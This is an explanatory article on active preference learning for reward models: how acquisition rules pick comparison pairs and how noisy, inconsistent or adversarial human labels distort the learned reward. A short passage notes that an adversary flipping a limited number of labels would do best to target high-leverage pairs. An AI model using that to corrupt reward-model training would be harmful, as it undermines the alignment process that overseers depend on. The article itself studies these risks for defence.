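# Active preference learning with noisy, inconsistent and adversarial human labels

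## How active preference learning works and how its labels go wrong

Active preference learning finds out what people want by asking them to compare options. A person looks at two options, such as two chatbot answers or two possible paths for a self-driving car, and says which is better. A program uses many of these judgements, called preference labels, to fit a reward model, a function that gives each option a score meant to match human preference. Engineers then train a language model or a robot to produce options that score well. The program actively chooses which pairs to show, instead of drawing them at random, because human judgements are slow and expensive and many pairs would barely improve the reward model.

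Choosing well which examples to label can save many labels. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, tested a selection method called BAL-PM on people's judgements of text summaries. It needed about 33% fewer labels than random choice to reach the same quality on summaries of Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, which its training data didn't include. An older selection method did no better than random choice on the Reddit posts, so selection doesn't always save labels. The saving also depends on reliable labels, and people skim, tire, change their minds, differ in taste and occasionally lie.

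### One round of the loop

Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, give a definition that fits most work on language models. The learner starts with a pool of instructions and a small set of pairs that someone has already judged. Each round then has four steps:

1. The current model writes several responses to each instruction in a batch, which gives a supply of candidate pairs.
2. An acquisition rule, a formula for how useful a label on each pair would be, scores the candidates, and the learner keeps the top few.
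3. A person says which response in each of those pairs is better.
4. The new labels join the old ones, and the learner updates the model on all of them.

In preference-based reinforcement learning, where the options are short clips of an agent's behaviour, the agent also trains on the latest reward model between rounds. This changes its behaviour, so the next clips differ from the last ones.

Labels are usually collected in batches because retraining a large model after every label is impractical. Melo and colleagues collected 320 labels in each of 75 rounds and retrained from scratch after each round. All 320 questions in a batch are therefore selected using the same model, with whatever errors it has at that point.

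### From an answer to an update

Nearly all of this work links scores to answers through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options, then

P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the reward gap, r(A) − r(B), matters. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To fit the scores, the learner minimises the cross-entropy loss. Write p for the probability above, and let y be 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. The loss on that one label is

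−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

This is small when the model gave a high probability to the answer it received, and grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in the other answer.

For example, a toy reward model might score chatbot answers on accuracy and brevity, with weights of 0.4 and 0.2. Answer A is one point more accurate than answer B and one point less brief, so the feature difference is (1, −1). The reward gap is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and p is 0.55. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.60. One step of gradient descent, with a step size of 1, adds (y − p) times the feature difference to the weights. That is 0.45 × (1, −1), which changes the weights to 0.85 and −0.25. The reward gap on this pair rises to 1.10 and p rises to 0.75.

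Suppose instead that the person meant A but clicked B. The step is now −0.55 × (1, −1), the weights become −0.15 and 0.75, and the model gives A only a 29% chance. The misclick also worsens predictions for pairs that nobody was asked about. For two other answers that are equally brief, one of them a point more accurate, the model gave the more accurate one a 60% chance before the update. The correct label raises that to 70%, but the misclick lowers it to 46%, so the model now slightly favors the less accurate answer.

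The size of the step depends on the feature difference and on how surprising the answer is. If the gap had started at 3 in A's favour, an answer for A would have multiplied the feature difference by 0.05, and an answer for B would have multiplied it by 0.95. Real reward models are neural networks with many more weights, but the same surprise term scales their updates.

### Which pair to ask about

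The simplest acquisition rule is random choice, which ignores the model altogether and serves as the baseline for everything else.

Uncertainty sampling selects the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 50% for labeling. Truong's lecture slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, give an example with three pairs, where the model puts 60%, 30% and 80% on the first answer. The rule picks the pair at 60%.

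Ensemble disagreement uses several reward models trained separately on the same labels. The learner selects for labelling the pair on which their predictions differ most, measured, for instance, by variance. In another of Truong's examples, three models give the first answer a 60%, 70% and 30% chance of being preferred in one pair, and 30%, 40% and 40% in another. The learner selects the first pair because its predictions fall on both sides of 50%, while those for the second are all below 50%.

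Uncertainty sampling and ensemble disagreement can rank the same pair very differently. If every model in the ensemble predicts exactly 50% for a pair, uncertainty sampling ranks it first, while ensemble disagreement gives it a score of zero. The models may all be right that people split evenly on the pair, in which case the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that more labels won't remove it. Disagreement between models is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. Expected information gain, the quantity behind BAL-PM, is a more careful version of the same idea. When Melo and colleagues replaced epistemic uncertainty with total uncertainty in their method, it did much worse, which they attributed to the noise in preference labels.

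D-optimal design comes from the statistics of planning experiments, and it works on feature differences directly. Go back to the toy model, and suppose that the learner has plenty of labels on pairs that differ in accuracy and hardly any on pairs that differ in brevity. The weights still compatible with the data form an ellipse, narrow in the accuracy direction and long in the brevity direction. D-optimal design picks the question that shrinks this ellipse fastest (with more features, an ellipsoid and its volume). In practice the learner keeps a running matrix of the information collected so far and looks for the feature difference that most increases its determinant. If the matrix holds 10 units of information on accuracy and 1 on brevity, the determinant is 10. One more accuracy question raises it to 11, and a brevity question raises it to 20. A brevity question with twice the feature difference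 raises it to 50, so the rule has a strong taste for pairs that differ a lot. (The full logistic version also weights each question by p(1 − p), which is largest for close calls.)

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this criterion measures how wide the uncertainty is but not where it lies. A pair whose reward gap is somewhere between 1 and 5 has a clear winner despite the wide interval, while a pair whose gap is between −0.5 and 0.5 has a narrow interval but an unknown winner. If the aim is to get the winner right on every pair, it is more useful to label the second pair, and their algorithms choose it. This is reasonable, but it sends annotators toward the pairs they find hardest.

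### How labels go wrong

Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators sometimes choose the lower-scoring option, and they do so more often when the two rewards are close. The probability is 45% at a reward gap of 0.2, 12% at a gap of 2, and under 2% at a gap of 4. Real annotators roughly follow this pattern. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They chose the same side again in 73.9% of the cases where their first preference had been strong, and in 58.6% of the cases where it had been slight. These figures are imprecise because there were only 75 comparisons, and some of the people who didn't choose the same side again may have chosen "about the same",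 which the scale included, rather than the other answer.

Labelers also make random slips, such as hitting the wrong button, at the same rate whether the pair is close or lopsided. Bradley–Terry has no term for this uniform noise. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) includes a 10% slip rate among the faults of its simulated teachers, which are programs that answer from a known reward with errors added on purpose. At a reward gap of 5, Bradley–Terry predicts that a labeler will pick the worse option in 0.7% of answers. With 10% slips, the actual rate is about 10%. The fitted model can account for the extra errors only by shrinking the gap, so it understates clear preferences.

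Careless annotators don't always make errors uniformly at random. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs so that 300 annotators had to uncover it with the mouse, which recorded what each person read. The annotators disproportionately skipped the later parts of responses. Someone who does this will judge most pairs well but go wrong when the decisive mistake is in the last paragraph. This noise is feature-dependent, meaning that the probability of an error depends on what is in the pair. The study also found that re-reading was associated with higher agreement between annotators and long reading times with lower agreement, so a slow answer is more likely a sign of a hard pair than of a diligent judge.

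Short-sightedness is the same kind of error. One of Lee and colleagues' simulated teachers gives each step of a clip 10% less weight than the next, so in a 50-step clip the first step counts about 0.6% as much as the last. The teacher's answers may still follow the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, but for the wrong reward, so collecting more of them makes the learner more confident in a reward that overrates endings. Human readers of chatbot text seem to give too much weight to the beginning instead.

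The Bradley–Terry model can account for some inconsistency over time, but not all of it. A person who picks A on three occasions out of four fits the model well enough, as someone with a mild preference for A, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They worry about answers that reflect no preference or that depend on the wording of the question. In one dataset of ratings, they found an annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, 16.7% of ratings on prompts with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points.

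In the same study, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If that is right, inconsistent annotators bias the ratings downward, and averaging won't remove the bias. The gap may be partly an artifact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent partly because the scale stops there. Annotators may also be more consistent when making comparisons than when giving ratings.

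Annotators also can't be relied on to catch a wrong label afterwards. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between chatbot responses and then justify their choices, but in 200 trials the page secretly showed them the response they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and some wrote reasons for preferring the rejected response.

Real disagreement between people breaks a more basic assumption, that each option has a single score. If three equal groups rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce those majorities. Even with a milder split, where 60% of people like short answers and 40% like long ones, Bradley–Terry fitted to all the labels gives short answers a small advantage, which matches neither group's preference. If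 engineers first reduce each pair to its majority label, the 40%'s preference is lost from the data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained reward models on both kinds of labels and found that the models favoured one response about as decisively on contested pairs as on pairs where everyone agreed.

An adversary who flips labels deliberately can look at each pair before deciding whether to lie, so no fixed error probability describes the flips, and the Bradley–Terry model offers no protection against them. Theorists usually assume a corruption budget instead, which caps the number of labels the adversary can reverse. Agreement rates don't show how common such lying is, because lies and honest disagreement look the same in the data.

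### How often annotators agree

Melo and colleagues put agreement between labelers at 60 to 75% and cite four papers for it, but the range is less well supported than it appears. *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data automatically, compares its own annotators' agreement with this range.

The 60% seems to come from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), who report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that they agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four options. Guessing would give 25%, so on a scale where guessing scores zero and perfect agreement scores one, their 60% is equivalent to about 73% on a two-way choice. Their agreement with hired labelers was lower, at 38% and 46% on two tasks, or roughly 59% and 64% by the same conversion. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports 73% agreement between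 researchers and 77% between labelers and researchers. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports that a single person matched the majority of three others 66% of the time. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses 25% and 35% label noise, but these are simulation settings and don't measure how often people agree.

Other figures fall both above and below this range. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives rates for two separate groups of labelers. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) covers 1,350 pairs of responses from AI agents that handle private information, and *SocialArena* (2026) used three annotators per item, who chose from four answers. Wu's participants re-judged pairs from HH-RLHF, a widely used set of chatbot conversations that already had labels.

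| Source | Who agrees with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labelers who produced the training data, with each other | 72.6% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labelers who produced none of it, with each other | 77.3% |
| *TaP* | Human annotators with each other | nearly 80% |
| *PrivacyAlign* | Human annotators with each other | 78.1% |
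| *SocialArena* | All three annotators, four possible answers | 39.2% |
| Wu | New participants with existing HH-RLHF labels | 56.1% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person, three days later | 68.0% |

The *SocialArena* figure is low partly because it requires three people to agree unanimously on one of four choices. Agreement between pairs of annotators, corrected for guessing as before, is equivalent to about 71% on a two-way question. Most of these numbers therefore fall between 70 and 80%, a little above the range that Melo and colleagues give. The exception is the HH-RLHF conversations, where Wu's participants matched the existing labels barely more often than chance, and even the dataset's own researchers had agreed with its annotators only 63% of the time. There is no single agreement rate for human preferences, so anyone planning to collect labels would do better to measure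 agreement on their own task.

### Why disagreement is not the same as error

If every pair has a right answer and two people each err independently with probability e, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2e(1 − e) of the time. Agreement of 73% then means that each is wrong about 16% of the time, not 27%. The old range of 60 to 75% agreement corresponds to error rates between 28% and 15%.

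Annotators often disagree because there is no single right answer. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair, and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in the first and 24% in the second. In the samples they read, the most common cause was response length, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second. Formatting, taste and vague prompts were also frequent causes, and a pair could have more than one. Errors in the chatbots' responses, which some annotators missed or minded less than others did, contributed to 14% and 24%. Very little of this disagreement is noise in the usual sense. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) usefully distinguishes noise, which comes from inattention or unclear guidelines and should be fixed, from signal, which comes from people's beliefs and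 experience and belongs in the data.

How much disagreement comes from oversights and how much from differing preferences depends on the task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers who discussed the comparisons reached about 95% agreement. Some of that may be politeness, but it suggests that a good part of the disagreement was about things somebody had overlooked, since summaries can be checked against the original post. Discussion probably wouldn't bring the same agreement among people who simply like different lengths of answer.

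Agreement can also make labels look more accurate than they are. The calculation above assumed that people err independently, but the mouse-tracking study gives a reason to doubt that. If two annotators skip the last paragraph and the mistake is there, they will agree and both be wrong.

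## Why choosing informative questions can magnify label errors

When a learner picks pairs at random, a wrong label has a limited effect because it doesn't change which pair is queried next, and many other labels provide overlapping information. Active querying weakens both protections. It also tends to select pairs that people often mislabel, and pairs where a single label changes the model a lot. These effects have different causes, and a system may show one without the others.

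### Close calls attract errors

Suppose half the pairs in a pool have a reward gap of 2 and half have a gap of 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the lower-reward option in 12% of the wide-gap pairs and 45% of the narrow-gap pairs. A hundred labels on randomly chosen pairs would therefore contain about 28 errors, while a hundred labels on narrow-gap pairs alone would contain about 45. *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) calls most active learning strategies "noise seeking" for this reason. They search for the boundary between two classes, where labels are least reliable, and in preference learning that boundary is where the two options have equal reward.

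*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) also uses a noise model in which the chance of a wrong label rises with the classifier's uncertainty. This assumption is more plausible late in training than early. A new model is uncertain about nearly everything, including pairs that any person would find easy, and it takes time before the pairs it finds hard are the ones annotators find hard. Selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement is also less exposed to label errors, because it skips pairs that all the models call a tie.

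The extra reversals don't bias the model if they occur at the rate the model predicts. Suppose the weights are right and the learner asks about a pair with a gap of 0.2. The person picks the better option 55% of the time, which moves the weights by 0.45 times the feature difference, and the worse option 45% of the time, which moves them back by 0.55 times the feature difference. These updates cancel on average. The same is true at any other gap, so it doesn't matter which pairs the rule selects.

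Labels on close pairs are more informative. For a given feature difference, the information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 0.25 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.10 at a gap of 2. The label on the pair with the wider gap is largely predictable, so it adds little.

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, turned this into an estimate of the saving. They studied logistic regression, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula on single examples instead of pairs. Let e be the share of labels that the best possible model gets wrong. Random choice then needs between 1/(4e) and 1/(2e) times as many labels as uncertainty sampling, given many labels, a model whose probabilities are right on average, and data spread symmetrically around the boundary. An error rate of 5% gives a saving of 5 to 10 times. Preference labels are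 nowhere near that clean, and at 25% the saving lies between nothing and a factor of 2. On 21 real datasets, the measured saving had a correlation of 0.79 with 1/e, and it was at least threefold wherever the error was below 10%. (BAL-PM's 33% saving on Reddit posts is a factor of 1.5, in line with the formula at 25% error. That may be a coincidence, since BAL-PM uses a different rule.)

Ordinary noise on close calls thus shrinks the benefit of active learning without making it harmful. Active learning does harm only when labels contain errors that the model doesn't account for, and some of these errors do more damage than others. Errors that are equally likely on every question do the least damage on close calls. If 10% of answers flip at random, they push the weights away from the right values by an average of 0.1 × (2p − 1) times the feature difference. That multiplier is 0.01 at a gap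 of 0.2 and 0.08 at a gap of 2.

The harmful errors occur mostly on close pairs and are biased in one direction. Suppose that annotators who see no clear winner tend to choose by length, so that 65% of them pick the longer answer even when it is slightly worse. If the longer answer is worse by 0.2, the model predicts that 45% will pick it. To fit the observed 65%, the model learns that the longer answer is better by 0.62. Collecting more labels on close pairs only reinforces this mistake. Choosing pairs at random would also have produced labels on pairs with a wide gap, where people judge the content, and those labels would have counteracted the bias.

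It's less clear how much this matters in practice. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) separated the effect of how many wrong labels uncertainty sampling collects from the effect of their being near the boundary. Uy used logistic regression on three classification datasets (tumours, banknotes and telescope signals) and flipped up to 30% of labels, either at random or more often on hard examples. On the tumour data, flips aimed at hard examples cut the advantage of uncertainty sampling by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points more than random flips did at six of the eight noise rates. On the other two datasets, aiming the flips at hard examples made no reliable difference.

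Uy then set the random flips so that uncertainty sampling collected about as many wrong labels under both kinds of noise. Errors on hard examples were not reliably more harmful than random ones, and on the telescope data they were sometimes less harmful. Averaged over whole runs, uncertainty sampling never did worse than random choice. This is reassuring, but every run started from 20 labels known to be right, and every example's flip probability was below 45%. So the experiment did not test errors like the length habit above, which makes the majority wrong.

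### A wrong answer can eliminate the right model

Some learners keep a list of candidate models, or hypotheses, and cross out every one that contradicts an answer. The hypotheses that remain make up the version space. The most informative question splits the version space most evenly, because an even split removes half of it whatever the answer. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) shows that this method finds the right hypothesis among N in a number of questions proportional to log N, provided that the answers are true and the questions divide the hypotheses in ways that meet certain conditions.

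Suppose a learner wants to know how many points of brevity a person would give up for a point of accuracy, and has an ordered list of 1,024 possible exchange rates. Each question asks the person to choose between a more accurate response and a briefer one, and each choice rules out half the remaining rates, so ten questions leave one rate. That rate is the true one only if all ten choices are correct. If each choice has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the probability that all ten are correct is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, so a 10% error rate in the labels leads to an error rate of about 65% in the result.

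Early errors do the most damage. Suppose the rates are numbered from 1 to 1,024 and the true rate is 300. The first question amounts to asking whether the rate is above 512, and the person wrongly answers yes, which rules out the first 512 rates. If the person answers the next nine questions correctly, each answer points to the lower half of the remaining rates, until only 513 is left. That rate is consistent with all ten answers, so the learner has no contradiction from which to detect the error. If the only error had been on the tenth question, the result would have been off by one.

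As Balcan and colleagues explain, a single answer can safely rule out a hypothesis only if some hypothesis agrees with every answer. Otherwise, the learner may discard the best hypothesis early. The learner also compares hypotheses on the questions it selected, and one that does badly on those may still be the best over all pairs. In *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) cite the risk of discarding the best hypothesis, along with the computation required, as reasons not to maintain a version space, the set of hypotheses not yet ruled out. Asking each question several times also helps, but it uses more labels.

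Most preference learners never rule out a hypothesis completely. They fit weights to all the labels, and Bradley–Terry gives even a very surprising answer some probability, so the correct hypothesis can recover from a wrong label as more answers come in. Recovery may be slow, though. For example, the correct hypothesis might put A ahead of B by a gap of 5, while a rival calls the pair a tie. One misclick for B then shifts the odds between the two hypotheses by a factor of about 75 in favour of the rival. Each right answer on an equally clear pair shifts them back by a factor of about 2, so it takes seven to offset the misclick.

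Zhao and Jun's main algorithm also uses a milder form of elimination. It works in rounds and removes a pair from its list of unresolved pairs once the pair's estimated reward gap is large enough. Each decision uses a whole round of labels, so an isolated error is unlikely to matter. But the guarantee assumes that answers follow the preference formula, and a steady bias could lead the algorithm to settle a pair with the wrong winner.

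### Informative pairs give each label more pull

If x is the feature difference between the two items in a pair, a gradient step of (y − p)x changes their reward gap by (y − p) times the squared length of x. Doubling the feature difference therefore quadruples the change for an equally surprising answer.

That describes a single step of gradient descent. If the learner refits the model to all its labels, unusual feature differences matter as well as long ones. At the fitted weights, the pushes from the old labels sum to zero. A new label adds an unbalanced push of (y − p)x, and the weights move until the labels balance again. The distance depends on the curvature of the loss, which is the information matrix H, the sum of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over all the labels including the new one. The weights therefore move by roughly

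H⁻¹x(y − p)

The inverse matrix H⁻¹ is also approximately the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. It is large in directions covered by few labels, so a label in one of those directions changes the estimated weights the most.

For example, suppose a learner has ten labels on pairs that differ by one point of accuracy and one label on a pair that differs by one point of brevity. All are close calls, so each label adds 1/4 to the information matrix. Another accuracy label raises the information on accuracy to 11/4 and, with p at 0.5, moves the accuracy weight by 0.5 / (11/4), or about 0.18. Another brevity label raises the information on brevity to 2/4 and moves the brevity weight by 0.5 / (2/4), or 1. A wrong brevity label therefore moves the brevity weight 5.5 times as far as a wrong accuracy label moves the accuracy weight.

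D-optimal design selects these pairs. Adding a pair multiplies the determinant of the information matrix by 1 + p(1 − p)xᵀH⁻¹x, where H is the matrix before the addition. The term xᵀH⁻¹x also governs how far the label moves the model's prediction for that pair. Among pairs with the same predicted probability, the most informative pair by this criterion is therefore also the one whose prediction a wrong label would change most.

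A wrong label is also harder to detect when it shifts the model's predictions strongly. Before the brevity label, the model gave each answer a 50% chance. After a wrong brevity label, it gives the wrong answer a 73% chance, so the label no longer looks surprising. After a wrong accuracy label, it gives the wrong answer only a 55% chance, so the label still stands out a little.

Each label's leverage falls as labels accumulate. Once the learner has ten labels on brevity, the next one moves that weight by 0.18 as well, and D-optimal design keeps returning to a thinly covered direction until its coverage catches up. The danger from a wrong label is greatest when the labelling budget runs out before then. Pairs that differ a lot also tend to have wide reward gaps, on which people make fewer honest mistakes. Slips and lies don't become rarer as the gap widens, and an adversary who can flip a limited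 number of labels would do well to target these pairs. For that reason, some defences against false answers give high-leverage labels less weight.

### Wrong answers steer the next questions

In active learning, each answer affects both the model's weights and the choice of later questions. In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak observe that many practical methods perform very well with a few labels but worse than random selection as the number grows. They take this as a sign that the first few labels often sidetrack the learner.

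The toy chatbot model shows how that can happen. A misclick changed its weights from 0.4 on accuracy and 0.2 on brevity to −0.15 and 0.75. Suppose the original weights were right. Uncertainty sampling now selects pairs whose answers score equally under the wrong weights, such as one where the first answer is 1 point more accurate and 0.2 points briefer. If the person picks that answer, as they would 61% of the time, the weights become 0.35 and 0.85. This label corrects most of the error in the accuracy weight but slightly increases the error in the brevity weight.

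In another pair, the first answer is two points more accurate and two points less brief. After the misclick, the model predicts a 14% chance that this answer is preferred, when the correct probability is 60%. Uncertainty sampling skips the pair because the prediction is far from 50%. The feedback can therefore miss errors that make the model confidently wrong, although it tends to correct those that leave the model unsure.

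Mixing in some random questions gives the learner a chance to find its confident mistakes. The version of uncertainty sampling that Mussmann and Liang analysed does this, though they included the random questions to make sure the labels cover every direction. With large batches, such as the 320 questions in the BAL-PM experiments, the learner takes longer to correct its mistakes. In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent trained on a faulty reward model may stop producing the clips that would reveal the fault.

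Active querying can make errors harder to notice, because many of the labels it saves would have exposed them. The search through 1,024 exchange rates used the fewest yes-or-no answers that can single one out, so none were left to check the others. Random questions would have needed roughly a thousand labels to reach the same precision. About 200 of those questions would have been about rates between 300 and 512, and nearly all the answers to them would have contradicted the first mistake.

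Choosing questions adaptively also violates an assumption behind the usual confidence bounds, which is that earlier answers had no influence on which pairs the learner asked about. Zhao and Jun therefore ask all the questions from the main rounds a second time and fit the final model only to the new answers, which nearly doubles the number of labels. A wrong label from the first pass no longer affects the weights directly, but it still influenced which questions were chosen.

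### When active learning keeps its advantage

Theorists compare methods by how fast the excess error falls, meaning the error beyond what the best possible model would make. Castro and Nowak worked this out for a threshold on a line, where the learner can ask about any point. The result depends on how quickly labels become reliable as the questions move away from the threshold. They assume that, near the threshold,

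|P(label is 1) − 1/2| is proportional to distance^(κ − 1)

When κ is 1, the probability jumps from below one half to above it. When κ is 2, it crosses one half in a straight line. At higher values the curve is flatter, so labels are close to coin flips across a wider band around the threshold. After n labels, the excess error of the best active method shrinks like n^(−κ/(2κ − 2)) for κ above 1, and that of the best passive method like n^(−κ/(2κ − 1)). The table uses these rates to show the labels needed to cut the excess error to a tenth, ignoring logarithmic factors.

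| κ | Labels near the threshold | Active querying | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear majority on each side | A fixed number of extra labels | 10 times as many |
| 2 | Reliability grows steadily with distance | 10 times as many | 32 times as many |
| 3 | Reliability grows slowly at first | 22 times as many | 46 times as many |
| Very large | Almost all coin flips | 100 times as many | 100 times as many |

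Uniform noise is the case where κ is 1. If 10% of answers are wrong everywhere, the upper bound on the excess error falls to a tenth of its value with every 29 further labels. If 40% are wrong, the same reduction takes 460 labels, but the error still falls exponentially. A high error rate therefore doesn't remove the advantage by itself, provided the algorithm allows for the errors.

Bradley–Terry noise corresponds to a κ of 2, as long as the reward gap changes steadily from one pair to the next, because the logistic curve is nearly straight where it crosses 50%. Active querying still has a real advantage in this case, but not an exponential one. The advantage in rate disappears if people answer almost at random over a wide band of near-ties. Excess error gives very little weight to mistakes on these pairs, so much of what the learner can't find out about them wouldn't have reduced its excess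 error.

Balcan and colleagues' algorithm, A², makes no assumption about the pattern of the noise. It requests labels for random examples from the region where the remaining hypotheses disagree. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on each hypothesis's error and removes a hypothesis only when its lower bound is above the smallest upper bound, so a single wrong answer can't eliminate a hypothesis. A² never needs many more labels than choosing examples at random, and in some problems, such as finding a threshold, it needs exponentially fewer if the noise is small enough compared with the target excess error.

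No method can get that exponential saving when the noise is large. Balcan and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of labels needed that is proportional to η²/ε², where η is the error rate of the best hypothesis and ε is the excess error the user will accept. With η at 25%, tightening ε from 5% to 1% raises η²/ε² from 25 to 625.

In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, Hanneke (2025) proved that active learning keeps some advantage for every class of models. The leading term in the number of labels it needs is always smaller than for passive learning, by a factor proportional to η. This is consistent with the last row of the table, which ignores constant factors. Mussmann and Liang found the same dependence on the error rate for logistic regression. Both results suggest that active querying saves many labels when the best reward model disagrees with 5%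 of them, but only a modest number when it disagrees with 25%, which is closer to what is usual for human preferences.

The theorem is about the best possible algorithm, and is less informative about uncertainty sampling with a few hundred labels. This kind of theory also usually assumes that examples and labels come from a fixed distribution. A chatbot that writes new responses after each update changes the distribution of examples, and an adversary who watches the questions can change the distribution of labels.

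Another approach is to stop trying to resolve near-ties. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) allows a classifier to abstain, and guarantees that it will do so only where the true label is close to a fair coin flip. This restores an exponential saving in labels and keeps the learner from seeking out noisy questions. A reward model can't abstain in the same way because it has to score every response, but the learner can still stop requesting labels for pairs that people find nearly equal.

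## How much performance is lost when labels are wrong

In theory, wrong labels usually shrink the advantage of active querying over random choice and sometimes reverse it. In experiments with wrong labels, active querying has sometimes stayed clearly ahead, sometimes tied and occasionally done worse. Few experiments vary both label accuracy and how questions are chosen, so many measure the harm from wrong labels without showing whether performance would have fallen less with random questions.

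### Simulated teachers

Early tests of preference-based reinforcement learning mostly used a simulated teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. For B-Pref, their 2021 benchmark, Lee and colleagues kept this perfect teacher and added five others, each with one fault:

- The stochastic teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it errs mostly on close calls.
- The mistaken teacher reverses the right answer 10% of the time, however clear the pair.
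- The skipping teacher gives no answer when neither clip earns much reward.
- The tie-declaring teacher marks two clips as equally good when their rewards are close.
- The myopic teacher gives later steps more weight than earlier ones.

The thresholds for skipping and for ties are both 10% of the agent's current average reward per clip, so they rise as the agent improves. If that average is 20, the teacher skips a pair when neither clip's reward reaches 2, and declares a tie when the two rewards differ by less than 2.

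The agents learned to make two simulated robots walk, one of them four-legged, and to make a robot arm press a button and sweep an object into place. The walking tasks allowed at most 2,000 labels and the arm tasks up to 20,000. Lee and colleagues scored each walking agent by dividing its true reward by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward.

Two learning algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tie-declaring teachers, but often did badly with the mistaken and stochastic ones. Later filtering methods such as RIME were designed to recover this lost performance. On the four-legged robot, the skipping and tie-declaring teachers were more useful than the perfect one. This is likely because the perfect teacher names a winner even when two clips are practically equal, and the learner then pushes their scores apart.

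The stochastic teacher's error rate also changes during training. Each step of the walking tasks earns a reward between 0 and 1, so two early clips from a robot that can barely stand might total 1 and 2. The teacher then picks the worse clip 27% of the time. Once clips total 20 and 30, it almost never makes this mistake. Its errors therefore fall mostly in the first batches, when each label has the most influence.

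The results show that wrong labels hurt active learners. Every run in this comparison chose its questions by ensemble disagreement, so the results don't show whether wrong labels hurt active learners more than they hurt learners that choose questions at random.

In a separate experiment on the four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues compared ways of choosing questions. Ensemble disagreement and uncertainty sampling both beat random choice. Picking pairs as unlike each other as possible did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. With the tie-declaring teacher and 2,000 questions, the two uncertainty-based rules drew more ties than the others but still produced better walkers.

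Ties are much less harmful than coin flips, though. The learner records a tie as y = 0.5, which moves the weights by (0.5 − p) times the feature difference. If the teacher had to choose randomly between equal clips, each answer would move the weights by either (1 − p) or −p times the feature difference. The average update is the same, but each forced choice misses it by half the feature difference, so the learner needs many forced choices to get what one tie provides. The result is therefore good evidence for active querying when annotators can say "about the same", but much weaker evidence when they have to pick a side.

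### Noise in the answer or in the preference

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) varied both the noise and the choice of questions in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They had in mind decisions such as which of two patients should get a kidney. Each simulated person scored an option by adding up 3 to 15 weighted features and answered 5 to 50 questions. The learner predicted that person's choices on 1,000 other pairs, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

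Two active methods were compared with random choice. One chose the pair nearest the current decision boundary, as in uncertainty sampling. The other, a Bayesian method, chose the pair with the highest expected information gain.

The researchers added two kinds of noise, one of which, response noise, shifts the difference between the two scores by a random amount just before the person answers. The Bayesian method outperformed random choice even when this noise was large, and at a standard deviation of 2 it was ahead after as few as 20 questions. The boundary method outperformed random choice when the noise was small but only matched it when the noise was large.

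With preference noise, the person's weights vary slightly around an average from question to question. Under this noise, both active methods did about as well as choosing questions at random at almost every noise level.

A little algebra suggests why the two differ. Let w be the person's average weights and x the feature difference, so that the true reward gap is w·x. Response noise has the same standard deviation σ on every pair. Preference noise has a standard deviation of σ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of features, so it grows with the size of the feature difference. If a pair has a gap of 1 and response noise with a standard deviation of 2, the person picks the better option 69% of the time. Doubling the feature difference doubles the gap but not the response noise, so the figure rises to 84%. If the noise is preference noise instead, it doubles too, and the figure stays at 69%. Under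 preference noise, an active learner therefore loses one of its main ways of getting a clearer answer, which is to ask about pairs that differ a lot.

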